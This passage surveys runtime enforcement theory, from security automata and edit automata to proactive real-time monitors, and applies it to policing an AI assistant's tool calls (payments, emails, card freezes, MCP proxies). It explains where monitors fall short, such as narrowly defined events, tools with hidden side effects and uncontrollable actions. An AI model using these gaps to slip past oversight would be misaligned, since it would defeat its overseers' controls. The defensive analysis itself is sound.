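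Erlingsson and Schneider used one of the two SASI prototypes, which worked on Java programs, to enforce a ban on sending messages after reading a file. SASI inserted code before each file read to change a stored state number, and before each message send to halt the program if it had already read a file.

Because the monitor shares the program's memory, SASI has to stop the program from changing the stored state, jumping past the checks or loading unchecked code. The Java prototype relied mainly on the language's type safety, which prevents a program from reaching the added variables or jumping into the middle of the added code. The other prototype, for Intel x86 processors, added a memory-protection policy to every program it rewrote. With this policy alone, three test programs took 1.4 to 3.6 times as long to run as the originals. All three ran faster with a specialised tool that enforced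 only memory protection, taking 1.3 to 2.4 times as long as the originals.

Schneider's class excluded mechanisms that modify the target, but he noted that inlined automata can enforce any policy that the class can. With inlining, the trusted computing base changes to include the rewriter and the compiler for the policy language, which together with their supporting code came to about 5,000 lines for the x86 prototype. Schneider and colleagues proposed having the rewriter produce a certificate that a smaller program can check, so that the company would have to trust only the checker.

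Erlingsson and Schneider did not think either prototype could become a practical tool. x86 code does not mark where a function call occurs, so policy authors had to reconstruct such events from sequences of instructions, which was awkward and error-prone. This made checking every machine instruction less powerful than it had seemed. The Java version was more promising because its code still names classes and methods. Tool calls have the same advantage because each one includes a tool name and arguments.

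### What counts as sending

Even with names available, someone has to decide which actions a rule covers. Schneider warns that his automaton enforces the informal rule against sending messages only if the predicate "Send" is true for every way the program can send one. There may be many ways, some of them deep in the system. The predicate for reading files must likewise cover every way to read one.

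It is easy to define an event too narrowly, as SASI's own example shows. Erlingsson and Schneider define "Send" as a call to one Java method that writes a single byte to a network connection. Java has other methods that write many bytes at once, and a program that used one would not trigger the check. The policy was only an illustration, but a complete version is difficult to write. Vanoverberghe and Piessens, in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language*, say that it is non-trivial to intercept every security-relevant event in code of this kind.

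The assistant currently has one tool that sends email. If the company adds a calendar tool that emails invitations to guests, the read-then-send automaton will allow an invitation containing customer data unless someone updates the predicate. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a monitor's location determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block. A monitor that receives only the calendar tool's name needs a separate description of what the tool does.

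Schneider suggests checking a formal rule by proving consequences from it or by running it on sample scenarios, which is simple when the rule is written as an automaton. Such tests can reveal a missing case only if someone thinks to include it. A more cautious company could apply the principle of fail-safe defaults and assume every tool can send email until someone confirms that it can't.

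## Edit automata and policies beyond safety (2002–2011)

Schneider's theorem covers monitors that either accept a program's next action or end the run. By the early 2000s, many working monitors could also drop, replace or add actions, because they ran arbitrary code when a program was about to break a rule. In *Edit Automata* (2003), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker extended their 2002 workshop paper to find out whether these powers let a monitor enforce more rules. The answer depends on whether the monitor may delay compliant actions. If it may, it can enforce the pay-then-confirm rule, which Schneider's monitors cannot.

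### Four kinds of monitor

Schneider's security automaton accepts or rejects a trace, whereas Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's monitors transform one trace into another. They define four kinds of monitor by what each may do with the next proposed action.

| Monitor | Possible responses to the next action |
|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Accept it, or end the run |
| Suppression automaton | Accept it, discard it and continue, or end the run |
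| Insertion automaton | Accept it, output other actions first, or end the run |
| Edit automaton | Any of these |

Truncation automata correspond to Schneider's monitors. All four kinds may have infinitely many states, so a monitor can record every action the program has attempted. An edit automaton can therefore buffer an action by suppressing it, storing it and inserting it later.

In their 2005 paper, Ligatti and colleagues reduced the edit automaton to two operations: inserting a single action and suppressing the current one. To accept an action, the automaton inserts a copy and suppresses the original. To end a run, it suppresses every action from then on.

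### Precise enforcement

Write M(σ) for the monitor's output after it has read the trace σ. A monitor precisely enforces a property P if it is sound and, for every trace σ,

P(σ) ⇒ M(σ′) = σ′ for every finite σ′ ≼ σ.

The monitor must accept each action of a compliant trace before it processes the next one. Ligatti and colleagues recommend this standard where a delay would change what the program does, as in an interactive program that needs an action's result to continue. A gate must also meet this standard because it cannot hold a call.

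Under this standard, the power to suppress or insert actions does not let a monitor enforce more policies, provided that the program may take any actions in any order. Suppose that a finite trace σ′ violates policy P but some longer trace τ that begins with σ′ satisfies it. If the program stops after σ′, soundness requires the monitor to output something other than σ′. If the program continues to τ, precise enforcement requires the monitor to have output exactly σ′ before the next action. The program may do either, so the monitor cannot meet both requirements. An enforceable P must therefore be a safety property, whether the monitor can truncate, suppress, insert or do all three. A gate that can replace an agent's calls can still enforce only safety properties if it must pass each call in a compliant trace unchanged as it arrives.

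The proviso matters because other software sometimes limits what a program can do. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a system that adds code to every program to close its open resources before it exits. A truncation automaton can then let a program open a resource, because the added code will close it.

The four kinds of monitor also differ in power on such systems. Suppose every run acquires a resource, uses it at most twice and releases it, and the owner wants to allow only one use. A suppression automaton can drop the second use and let the release through. A truncation automaton would have to end the run before the release. An insertion automaton can insert a release and then end the run. It can also enforce a minimum of one use by inserting a use before the release, which a suppression automaton cannot do. Ligatti and colleagues prove that, as precise enforcers, insertion automata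 are strictly stronger than suppression automata, and edit automata are no stronger than insertion automata.

For an AI agent, this kind of help has to come from the software around the model, because an untrusted model could propose any call next. For example, if the payment service itself sends a confirmation after each transfer, a simple monitor can safely let the transfer through.

### Effective enforcement

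Effective enforcement drops the demand for step-by-step agreement. The monitor must still be sound, but it needs to preserve only the meaning of a complete compliant trace:

P(σ) ⇒ M(σ) ≅ σ.

Whoever models the system chooses the equivalence relation ≅. For example, closing a file twice might be equivalent to closing it once, or two traces might be equivalent if they differ only in the order in which a program opens two files. The relation must not make a compliant trace equivalent to a violating one.

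Effective enforcement separates the four kinds of monitor even when the program is unconstrained. In one of the 2003 examples, users must log in with authentication, and the system treats an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one as equivalent to the authenticated login alone. A suppression automaton drops the unauthenticated login. If the user then authenticates, the output is equivalent to the input, and if not, nobody has logged in. An insertion automaton has no good response to the unauthenticated login. Accepting it breaks the rule if the user does nothing more, and ending the run is wrong if the user was about to authenticate. Inserting an authenticated login also fails, because the user's own authenticated login would then be the second, and the system does not treat two as equivalent to one.

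Another example, about San Francisco cable cars, gives a policy that an insertion automaton can enforce and a suppression automaton cannot. A passenger must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding, and showing it twice does no harm. An insertion automaton adds a ticket check when the passenger boards. A suppression automaton can't accept the boarding, because the passenger might never show a ticket, and can't suppress it, because the passenger might show one later.

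A third rule requires an edit automaton. A customer in a market who takes n apples must pay for n apples, either before or after taking them. The monitor holds whichever action comes first until the other arrives and then outputs both together, much as a database holds the steps of a transaction until it can commit them all.

### What truncation can enforce

Schneider's argument also applies to effective enforcement, at least when equivalent traces must be identical, so truncation automata can still enforce only safety properties.

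Ligatti and colleagues also prove a converse, which Schneider's theorem lacks. A truncation automaton can enforce every safety property that permits the empty trace, provided a program can decide whether any given finite trace complies. This holds for an idealised automaton with unlimited memory and the ability to stop any action.

The condition about the empty trace excludes exactly one computable safety property, the rule that forbids every trace. A monitor that ends the run at once still outputs the empty trace, which this rule also forbids. No output satisfies the rule, so no sound monitor can enforce it.

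A looser equivalence lets truncation automata enforce a few properties beyond safety. Suppose a program must first close a login window and may reopen it later only if it closes it again. Suppose also that the system treats every compliant trace as equivalent to closing the window once. This rule is not a safety property, because the trace "close, open" violates it but can be extended to "close, open, close", which satisfies it. A truncation automaton can still enforce the rule by accepting the first "close" and then ending the run. Ligatti and colleagues expect such cases to be uncommon in practice.

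### Infinite renewal properties

The 2003 report covers only finite traces. In that setting, an edit automaton can enforce any decidable property that permits the empty trace. It buffers actions while the trace so far violates the property and releases them when the trace complies again. It therefore outputs a compliant trace unchanged and cuts a violating one back to its longest compliant prefix.

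Infinite traces break this result, because the monitor may wait forever for the moment of release. In 2005, Ligatti and colleagues identified the properties for which the method still works. P is an infinite renewal property if, for every infinite trace σ,

P(σ) ⇔ P(σ′) for infinitely many finite σ′ ≼ σ.

The definition requires that an infinite trace satisfy the property if and only if infinitely many of its finite prefixes do. It places no condition on finite traces.

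They prove that an edit automaton can enforce every infinite renewal property that permits the empty trace and that a program can decide on finite traces. The equivalence is identity, so the automaton outputs every compliant trace unchanged. The proof uses the same buffer. On an infinite compliant trace, the automaton releases the buffer infinitely often, so every action is eventually output. If an infinite trace violates the property, there is a last release, and the output ends there as a finite compliant trace.

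Every safety property is a renewal property. If an infinite trace satisfies a safety property, so do all its prefixes. If it violates the property, some prefix contains a violation that no later action can correct, so only the finitely many shorter prefixes can comply. Some renewal properties are liveness properties, such as a rule that any program that acts must eventually perform an audit. Others are neither safety nor liveness properties. Ligatti and colleagues describe a policy that is satisfied when a user collects credentials and then logs in, any number of times, but never as the administrator. It is not a safety property because a user who has collected credentials without logging in can still comply, and it is not a liveness property because a user who has logged in as the administrator cannot.

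Edit automata can enforce slightly more than the theorem covers. The extra cases are properties where the monitor can determine, from a finite part of the trace, the only infinite trace that would comply. For example, a rule might require a program either to do nothing or to send a heartbeat signal forever. An endless series of heartbeats complies, but its only compliant prefix is the empty trace, so this is not a renewal property. The monitor can still enforce the rule, because once the program proposes its first heartbeat, the monitor can ignore the program and output heartbeats forever. Ligatti and colleagues think this corner case adds little.

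### Enforcing the pay-then-confirm rule

Read literally, the pay-then-confirm rule requires only that some confirmation come after each payment, so one confirmation can cover several earlier payments. A finite trace complies if it contains no payment after the last confirmation. An infinite trace with infinitely many payments complies exactly when it also has infinitely many confirmations, and the prefix ending at each confirmation complies. An infinite trace with finitely many payments complies exactly when a confirmation follows the last payment, and every prefix from that confirmation on complies. In both cases, an infinite trace complies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do, so the rule is an infinite renewal property.

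The table shows how the buffer works in a run where the assistant pays Ms Ortega, looks up her address, confirms the payment, and then pays a second customer without confirming. The monitor enforces no other rule.

| Proposed call | Buffer afterwards | Output at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `read_inbox()` | empty | call 1 |
| 2. `transfer("Ortega", 400)` | call 2 | nothing |
| 3. `read_file("customers/ortega.pdf")` | calls 2 and 3 | nothing |
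| 4. `send_email("ortega@mail.example", "Your refund of $400 is on its way.")` | empty | calls 2, 3 and 4 |
| 5. `transfer("Weber", 250)` | call 5 | nothing |
| The run ends | call 5 | nothing |

The output is calls 1 to 4, which satisfy the rule. Ms Ortega has her money and her confirmation, but the second customer has neither. If the assistant had confirmed the second payment, the output would have matched the input exactly. The monitor also delays call 3, although that call is harmless, because the construction preserves the order of calls.

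The monitor could also write the missing confirmation itself. The 2003 report notes that an edit automaton can insert a required action and later suppress the program's own version if it arrives. This is transparent only if the company accepts the monitor's wording as equivalent to the assistant's.

### One confirmation for each payment

A company would probably want each payment to have its own confirmation. Write t₁ for the first transfer and c₁ for its confirmation, and so on, and suppose a busy assistant produces

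t₁, t₂, c₁, t₃, c₂, t₄, c₃, …

The infinite trace complies because a confirmation follows every payment. But the assistant always makes a new payment before it confirms the previous one, so at least one payment is outstanding at every moment after t₁. The only compliant prefix is the empty trace, so the rule is no longer a renewal property. The monitor would buffer every call forever and never make a payment. The corner case does not help, because the assistant could continue in many compliant ways. Ligatti and colleagues make the same point about a program that must close every resource it opens, where two resources are enough to cause the problem.

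Real runs end, and this rule is enforceable on finite traces. But the buffer would hold the first payment until every payment had its confirmation, which might not happen until the end of a run lasting weeks. The delay has no upper limit, which is visible only in the model with infinite traces.

The company could allow only one outstanding payment at a time. That rule is a renewal property, because each confirmation completes a transaction, but it forbids the overlapping payments in the trace above. Alternatively, the company could decide that the order of calls about different payments doesn't matter. The monitor can then release t₁ and c₁ together when c₁ arrives, t₂ and c₂ when c₂ arrives, and so on. Each release leaves a compliant output, and a payment that never gets a confirmation stays in the buffer without blocking the others. With this looser equivalence, the monitor effectively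 enforces one confirmation for each payment.

Renewal properties are closely related to response properties, a class in the safety–progress hierarchy, which is a finer classification of properties. An infinite trace satisfies a response property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes pass some test. For a renewal property, the test is whether the prefix itself complies. For the rule of one confirmation per payment, a prefix can instead be tested on whether the assistant has confirmed every payment that was outstanding when the test was last passed. The trace above passes this test infinitely often, so on infinite traces the rule is a response property. A monitor that released its buffer whenever the test was passed would be unsound, since the assistant might stop there with newer payments unconfirmed. Buffering therefore enforces a response property only if the finite traces that pass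 the test are the ones that satisfy the rule.

### Making a run end

The eventual-stop rule fails the renewal condition for the opposite reason: an endless run violates it, yet every finite prefix of that run complies.

No edit automaton can enforce it exactly. On an endless run, a sound monitor can release only finitely many calls, say 40. Now suppose the assistant makes the same first 41 calls and then stops. This run complies, so a transparent monitor must output all 41. But up to that point the monitor has received the same calls as in the endless run, so it releases at most 40. Buffering and insertion do not help, because the monitor still cannot determine whether the run will end.

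A limit of 200 calls is a safety property, and a truncation automaton can enforce it with a counter. Every run within the limit ends, so the monitor is also sound for the eventual-stop rule. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker call this conservative enforcement, which requires soundness but not transparency. However, the monitor cuts off runs that would have ended by themselves after more than 200 calls. A higher limit cuts off fewer of them, but any limit will cut off some run that would have ended one call later.

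The limit can also interfere with other rules. Suppose call 200 is a transfer and call 201 its confirmation. If the limit applies to the calls the assistant proposes, the run ends with the transfer still in the buffer, and the customer receives nothing. If it applies to the calls that leave the buffer, the buffer releases both calls, but the limit allows the transfer and blocks the confirmation, which breaks the pay-then-confirm rule. Two monitors that are each sound can therefore fail in combination if the company connects them in the wrong order.

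### What the definitions leave open

In *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, Bielova and Massacci (2008) tried, as an exercise, to use the theorem in the original work to prove that the market automaton in the same work enforces its rule. They could not. The theorem constructs a different automaton from the one drawn in that work.

The original work stated the market rule only in English, so Bielova and Massacci first had to decide which traces comply. They read the rule as requiring a customer who takes apples first to pay immediately. If the customer does something else, the drawn automaton issues a warning. They then compared the two automata on several traces, including these:

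| Proposed actions | Output of the drawn automaton | Output of the constructed automaton |
|---|---|---|
| pay(1), take(1) | take(1), pay(1) | pay(1), take(1) |
| take(1), pay(2), take(2) | warn | nothing |
| take(1), browse, pay(2), take(2) | warn, take(2), pay(2) | nothing |
| pay(1), browse, pay(2), take(2), browse | browse, warn | nothing |

On the compliant trace in the first row, the two outputs differ only in order, which the rule ignores. On the other traces, the constructed automaton outputs nothing because only the empty prefix complies. The drawn automaton makes repairs, but these do not always match the English description either. As Bielova and Massacci read that description, the second trace should produce the valid purchase of two apples.

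They classify edit automata to locate the difference. A "late" automaton always outputs a prefix of its input, so it can delay actions but never add new ones. An "all-or-nothing" automaton is a late automaton that, at each step, either releases everything it holds or suppresses the current action. The theorem's proof constructs only all-or-nothing automata that always output the longest compliant prefix, which they call "Ligatti automata". But the automata that people write by hand may insert warnings or correct mistakes.

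The theorem holds despite the objection, but its definition of enforcement is incomplete as a guide to monitor design, because soundness and transparency do not determine which compliant trace the monitor should output in place of a violating one. Suppose the assistant transfers $600 to Ms Ortega, proposes another $600 the same day and then turns to other customers. The theorem's automaton suppresses the second transfer and every later call in the run, because no continuation can repair the trace. Another monitor could drop only the second transfer and allow the later calls. Both are sound and transparent for the daily cap, but only the second monitor leaves the company with a usable assistant. A company therefore has to specify both which traces it forbids and how the monitor should handle violations.

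### Programs that wait for results

Another assumption behind edit automata is that a program will keep proposing actions whether or not it receives anything back. Many programs need a result before they can continue. For example, a program that reads a line of input and prints it has nothing to print if the monitor holds the read.

Ligatti and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem in 2005. Their buffering monitor reports to the program that each held action has succeeded. This doesn't work for an email if the monitor has to see how the program uses the reply before deciding whether to allow the email, because no reply comes until the email is sent. Time-dependent actions are also a problem because they may behave differently after a delay. For example, if the assistant proposes a transfer just before midnight and the monitor releases it just after, the transfer counts towards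 the next day's cap.

In *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*, Ligatti and Reddy (2010) replaced edit automata with the mandatory results automaton. In this model, every action returns a result to the program, possibly an empty one, and the monitor can change results as well as actions. For instance, it could remove account numbers from a file before passing the file to the program.

This suits tool-using agents, which read the results of their calls before they continue. In the buffer table, the assistant's call 3 reads a file to find Ms Ortega's email address. An edit automaton holds the call, on the assumption that the confirmation will come anyway. But the assistant needs the address to write the confirmation, and the monitor will not release the file until it receives the confirmation, so neither can proceed. If the company accepts the change of order, the monitor can avoid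 this by letting the file read go ahead of the transfer and returning the file's contents at once. For the transfer, it can return a message that the payment is queued, and the assistant can then write the confirmation.

*Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) shows that monitors that must return results can still enforce strictly more than safety properties, including some nontrivial liveness properties. Such a monitor can still buffer an action if it can supply the result without carrying the action out. This can be possible for a queued payment, but not for a file read whose contents the assistant needs.

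A monitor's powers thus vary from one action to the next. Ligatti and colleagues noted in 2005 that a monitor cannot suppress some actions and cannot insert others, for example because they need a secret key that it lacks. In *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015), Khoury and Hallé account for this variation by arranging all possible actions in a lattice, a type of partial ordering, based on how much control the monitor has over each. They then work out which properties remain enforceable.

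## Limits set by computation, memory and control (2000–2025)

The proof that a truncation automaton can enforce almost any safety property assumes a computable test for compliance, unlimited memory and the power to stop any action. Real monitors often lack at least one of these. The 60-second freeze violates the last assumption, because no monitor can stop time from passing.

### Deciding whether a prefix is bad

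Suppose the company gives its assistant another tool, `run_script(code)`, and allows it to run only scripts that eventually stop. An endless script breaks this rule as soon as the assistant runs it, and no later call can undo the violation, so the rule is a safety property. But a monitor that enforced it exactly would have to determine whether any given script stops. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can solve. A trial run doesn't help, because a slow script looks like an endless one until it stops.

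Schneider's three conditions do not exclude such rules. Mahesh Viswanathan's doctoral thesis, *Foundations for the Run-Time Analysis of Software Systems* (2000), added the missing requirement that the monitor's test on finite traces be computable. Every policy a monitor can enforce is therefore co-recursively enumerable (coRE), meaning that some procedure rejects every violating program after finitely many steps but may run forever on a compliant one. The procedure simulates the program on more and more inputs, for more and more steps, and applies the monitor's test to each prefix the program produces. If the program can violate the policy, the procedure eventually finds a bad prefix. No such procedure exists for the rule about scripts that stop.

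A policy can be coRE and still be unenforceable. Suppose the company allows only scripts that never stop, such as background services. A procedure can reject any violating script by running it until it stops, so this rule is coRE. But a monitor cannot enforce it, because the monitor has to decide before the script takes effect, and no finite trial run can show that a script will never stop. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, also treat coRE as only an upper bound, since the monitor needs a way to intervene that complies with the policy.

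### Analysing, monitoring and rewriting

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider compare monitoring with two other ways to enforce a policy. A static analyser reads a program's text and accepts or rejects the program before it runs. A rewriter changes the program so that it always complies. If the original program already complied, the new version must behave equivalently.

Monitors and rewriters can enforce a ban on single transfers above $1,000, but no static analyser can correctly judge whether every program obeys it. Adding a $2,000 transfer to the end of any program that makes no transfers produces a program that breaks the ban exactly when the original finishes, so such an analyser would solve the halting problem. A monitor only has to read the amount in each proposed transfer, and a rewriter can insert the same check into the program, as SASI did.

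A rule about a secret file, close to one that Hamlen and his co-authors discuss, shows how rewriting differs from monitoring. Nothing a program sends out may depend on whether a folder contains `layoffs.pdf`. A monitor that can only end the run has no good moment to do so. When the program lists the folder, it may go on to ignore the file's name or act on it, and even the message it then sends may be one it would have sent anyway. A rewriter can replace the listing operation with one that always omits the file. The new program cannot reveal whether the file is there because it never receives that information, and a program that already complied sends the same messages as before. The monitors of Ligatti and Reddy, which can alter results, could do the same for an assistant by removing the name from the tool's reply.

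Monitoring avoids the halting problem in the transfer example because the monitor only has to judge the finite sequence of actions so far plus one proposed action. The analyser has to predict every run of an arbitrary program, on all inputs and with no limit on length. The monitor can also work without the program's text, which suits language models, since nobody can determine a model's future tool calls by inspecting its parameters. However, the company learns of a violation only when the assistant attempts it.

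### Remembering what happened but not when

Schneider had considered how much memory a monitor needs. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studied the kind of information it keeps. His "shallow history automaton" remembers which actions have occurred but not their order or number. Its state is a finite set H of past actions. If it allows action a, its next state is

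δ(H, a) = H ∪ {a}.

If δ(H, a) is undefined, the monitor rejects the action.

This is enough for any rule that forbids one action once another has occurred, including the read-then-send rule. The monitor blocks outside email whenever H contains a read of a customer file. Fong shows that it is also enough for several established policies. Under the Chinese Wall policy, a consultant who has seen one company's data may not open a competitor's. Another policy sorts programs by what they do, so a program that opens a network connection counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files.

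The shallow monitor cannot enforce a policy in which the next allowed event depends on the order of earlier ones. Fong's simplest counterexample is a policy that allows only the sequences abcd and badc and their prefixes. After ab the monitor must allow c, and after ba it must allow d. But H is {a, b} in both cases, so the monitor also allows abdc, which breaks the policy.

The same problem arises when a company approves a recipient for personal data, withdraws the approval and later restores it. The monitor should block an email with personal data after the withdrawal and allow it after the restoration. H contains "approve" and "withdraw" at both times, so the monitor cannot distinguish them. It could if it erased the approval from H when the withdrawal arrived, and Fong defines monitors that forget in this way. But he also proves that an ordinary execution monitor can enforce some policies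 that no monitor of this kind can. With two actions there are only four possible sets to remember but eight sequences of length three, so at least two sequences must leave the monitor in the same state, and it cannot enforce a policy that treats all eight differently.

Whether a shallow monitor can enforce the daily cap depends on what counts as an action. If the assistant sends Ms Ortega $400 three times in a day, the three calls are identical and H records only one. A monitor that allows the second transfer must therefore allow the third, which takes the total to $1,200. If every transfer carries its own transaction number, H contains three distinct actions and the monitor can add up their amounts. Fong points out that if each action carries its position in the trace, a shallow monitor can enforce everything an ordinary one can, because the set then reveals the order. Numbering the actions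 thus restores the memory that the restriction removed, but the set grows with every call.

### Actions a monitor can only observe

Even with a computable test and a full history, a monitor may be unable to prevent the action that breaks the rule. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) adds this limit to Schneider's setting. It divides actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent by ending the run, and a set O of actions that the monitor can only observe. A tick of the clock belongs in O, and for most monitors an administrator's decision to change someone's permissions does too.

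An application learns of Anthropic's hosted web searches only after they have run, so at best they belong in O too. The application's monitor therefore cannot exactly enforce a ban on searching after the assistant reads the salary file. It can stop the assistant from reading the file, but that also blocks runs in which no search would have followed.

Basin and colleagues also specify a set U of traces that can occur at all. In their examples with a clock, U contains the infinite traces with infinitely many ticks and the finite prefixes of those traces, since time never stops. A property P meets their generalised safety condition if, for every σ in U,

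¬P(σ) ⇒ there is a finite σ′ ≼ σ, not ending in an action from O, such that, for every τ in U with σ′ ≼ τ, ¬P(τ).

Unlike the ordinary definition, the new one requires the irreparable prefix to end in an action the monitor could have blocked. The two definitions are equivalent if U contains all traces and O is empty.

Basin and colleagues then prove what Schneider's theorem left open, a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Provided that a program can decide which finite traces belong to U, a monitor that ends runs can enforce P exactly if and only if

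- P meets the generalised safety condition;
- a program can decide whether any given finite trace has a compliant continuation in U;
- the empty trace complies.

A rule can be enforceable even if it refers to actions the monitor cannot control. One of their examples forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the clock ticks, but it can refuse the login. Similarly, under the personal-data rule, an administrator may withdraw a recipient's approval at any time, and the monitor only has to block the next email. If the company instead required that no unapproved person ever hold personal data, withdrawing approval from someone who already held some would break the rule, and the monitor could not prevent it.

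### Why refusal cannot meet a deadline

Schneider had already described such a rule in 2000. Under what he called real-time availability, nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property because no later action can undo the delay once the limit has passed, but the passage of time, rather than an action, causes the violation.

The 60-second freeze rule has the same defect. If a customer reports a lost card at second 0 and the assistant does nothing, the trace can still comply after 60 ticks, since the assistant could freeze the card before the next tick. The 61st tick breaks the rule. That tick is in O, and every shorter prefix had a compliant continuation, so the rule fails the generalised condition. Basin and colleagues give the same argument for a service that must deliver within three ticks of a request. Ending the run makes matters worse,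 because the clock keeps going and the assistant can no longer freeze the card.

If the monitor could refuse lost-card reports, it could satisfy the rule by refusing all of them. This would leave every lost card active, and the monitor would be sound but not transparent, because it would refuse even reports that the assistant would have handled in time.

Schneider observes that his availability rule becomes enforceable if the limit counts execution steps instead of seconds. The company could likewise require the assistant to freeze the card within five calls of a report. If the assistant made five calls without freezing the card, the monitor would end the run before a sixth. The trace would comply with the rule, but the card would still be active. The rule would limit what else the assistant may do before the freeze without ensuring the freeze the customer needs.

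### Checking a policy in advance

A company would like to know before deployment whether anyone can build a monitor for its policy. Basin and colleagues determine how hard it is to answer that question for several ways of writing the policy.

| Form of the policy | Deciding whether a monitor can enforce it |
|---|---|
| Finite automaton | PSPACE-complete |
| Linear temporal logic (rules about order, without time limits) | PSPACE-complete |
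| Metric temporal logic (rules with time limits) | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Pushdown automaton (an automaton with a stack) | Undecidable |

A problem in PSPACE can be solved with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, and one in EXPSPACE may need exponentially more. "Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in its class. Time limits make the problem harder because a formula can express a large limit in a few digits, but the method behind the result expands it into individual ticks. These are worst cases, and the company does this computation when it designs the policy, not at each tool call.

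By the theorem, a policy is unenforceable if an uncontrollable action can turn a compliant trace into a violating one. In a simple deterministic automaton, such an action appears as a transition from a permitted state to rejection. With one card, the automaton for the freeze counts the seconds since the report, and a tick from its last permitted state leads to rejection. The check therefore identifies the problem before anyone writes a monitor. Basin and colleagues also show how to construct a monitor from a policy that is in one of the decidable forms and passes the check.

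Whether a monitor can enforce a given policy depends on which events it can prevent and which it can only observe. In one example, a system must undo all its steps in reverse order after a failure. A monitor can enforce this policy if it can prevent failures. If it can only observe them, it cannot enforce the policy, because a second failure may interrupt the undoing.

### Monitors that act before the deadline

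All these results concern monitors that can only refuse. Later work gave the monitor the power to act. Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt presented proactive enforcement, in which a monitor both prevents actions and causes them. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022), then considered causing and suppressing actions under policies that mention particular values, such as card numbers, as well as times. In that logic the freeze reads

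□ ∀c (report(c) → ♢[0,60] freeze(c)).

Here □ means "at all times" and ♢[0,60] means "at some point within the next 60 seconds". The formula means that whenever someone reports card c, a freeze of that card follows within 60 seconds.

Their 2022 monitor responded only to events in the system, so it could not act if the assistant was silent when the deadline arrived. Hublet, Lima and colleagues removed this restriction in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024) and extended the method to richer policies in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025). The new monitor runs whenever the system reports events and before each tick of the clock, when it can cause an action even if the system has done nothing. It keeps a list of duties with deadlines, removes a duty when the system fulfils it, and otherwise performs the duty itself at the last permitted moment.

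| Second | Event | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A customer reports card 4417 | Records a duty to freeze it by second 60 |
| 12 | Another customer reports card 9023 | Records a duty to freeze it by second 72 |
| 20 | The assistant freezes card 4417 | Removes the duty |
| 72 | The clock is about to advance, and card 9023 is still active | Freezes card 9023 |

The monitor still cannot control the clock, but it no longer needs to, because it can insert actions. Insertion adds nothing to precise enforcement when a program may do anything and the monitor can stop any action. When some actions are unstoppable, the monitor needs insertion to meet the deadline. It must also run on its own schedule, because an insertion automaton that received only the assistant's calls could not act while the model was still composing its reply.

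No algorithm can decide, for every policy in this logic, whether it is enforceable. Hublet and colleagues therefore use formal rules that a program can check against the text of the policy. Every policy that passes is enforceable, although some enforceable policies fail. The freeze policy passes because its deadline is finite, the monitor can cause a freeze, and the monitor never has to freeze infinitely many cards. The number of cards is finite because every card number comes from a report that has already occurred. The rules also give each type of action a single role, so a policy that passes never requires the monitor to both cause and suppress actions of the same type.

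Hublet and colleagues use "enforceable" in a weaker sense than in the 2012 theorem, since they require only that the monitor be sound. A monitor that froze every card as soon as someone reported it would meet this requirement. A monitor that waits until the last moment to freeze a card is also transparent, because if the assistant freezes the card in time, the monitor never acts and the trace is unchanged.

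### What the freeze requires in practice

A monitor can therefore enforce the 60-second freeze if it can freeze cards itself, but not if it can only refuse calls. For a real assistant, enforcement by freezing cards also depends on several arrangements that the logic does not cover.

When the report arrives, the monitor needs a signal that identifies the card. A web form with a field for the card number provides this directly. If customers write ordinary emails, something has to recognise the report in free text, and a missed report creates no duty. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (Hublet, Basin and colleagues, 2025) makes developers responsible for this link between system and monitor. They must ensure that the system's actions report the right events and that the system carries out the changes the monitor orders.

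The monitor also needs its own authority to freeze cards and a connection to the card service that does not pass through the model. If it could only prompt the assistant to call `freeze_card`, it could not guarantee that the card would be frozen in time. It needs a reliable clock and must keep running when the assistant crashes or another rule ends the run. All of this becomes part of the rule's trusted computing base.

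In the formal model, an action that the monitor causes takes effect at once, but a real card service takes time to respond and sometimes fails. If a freeze can take ten seconds, the monitor must request it by second 50 to meet a 60-second deadline, or earlier to leave time for a retry. If the service has no upper limit on its response time, even an immediate request cannot guarantee that the card will be frozen in time.

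The monitor's speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. Hublet and colleagues' tool, EnfGuard, enforced the policies in their six benchmarks at rates of up to 1,000 to 10,000 events per second, far more than one assistant generates. False reports are a greater worry, because a monitor that must act on every report will also freeze a card when an attacker reports someone else's. The company therefore has the same 60 seconds to check who is making the report.

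## Complete mediation and tamper-proofness for agents (2025–2026)

The theorems on enforceable rules assume that every relevant action reaches the monitor. This is easier to arrange in an operating system, because a program can reach the kernel only through system calls, and a published standard specifies their side effects. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that agents' tools have no such standard. They are described in ordinary language, and nobody has to declare their side effects. A tool may therefore do things its name and description don't reveal, and the monitor's position determines whether it can catch them.

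### Three places for a monitor

A monitor can run inside the agent's own software at tool dispatch, after the application receives a proposed call but before it runs the matching code. The monitor receives the tool's name and all its arguments, so in a call to `send_email` it can read both the recipient and the text. Once the tool's code starts to run, the monitor receives no further information until the result comes back.

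A monitor can also run in a proxy between the agent and its tools. Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A client inside the agent's application connects to a tool server, a program that offers one or more tools, and receives the tools' names, descriptions and argument formats. When the model requests a tool, the client sends the request to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

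MCP has no built-in step that checks a call against a policy. Microsoft described this gap in April 2026 when it introduced its Agent Governance Toolkit, which adds such a step between client and server. The toolkit checks each call separately, so it cannot yet enforce the read-then-send rule, which requires relating one call to another.

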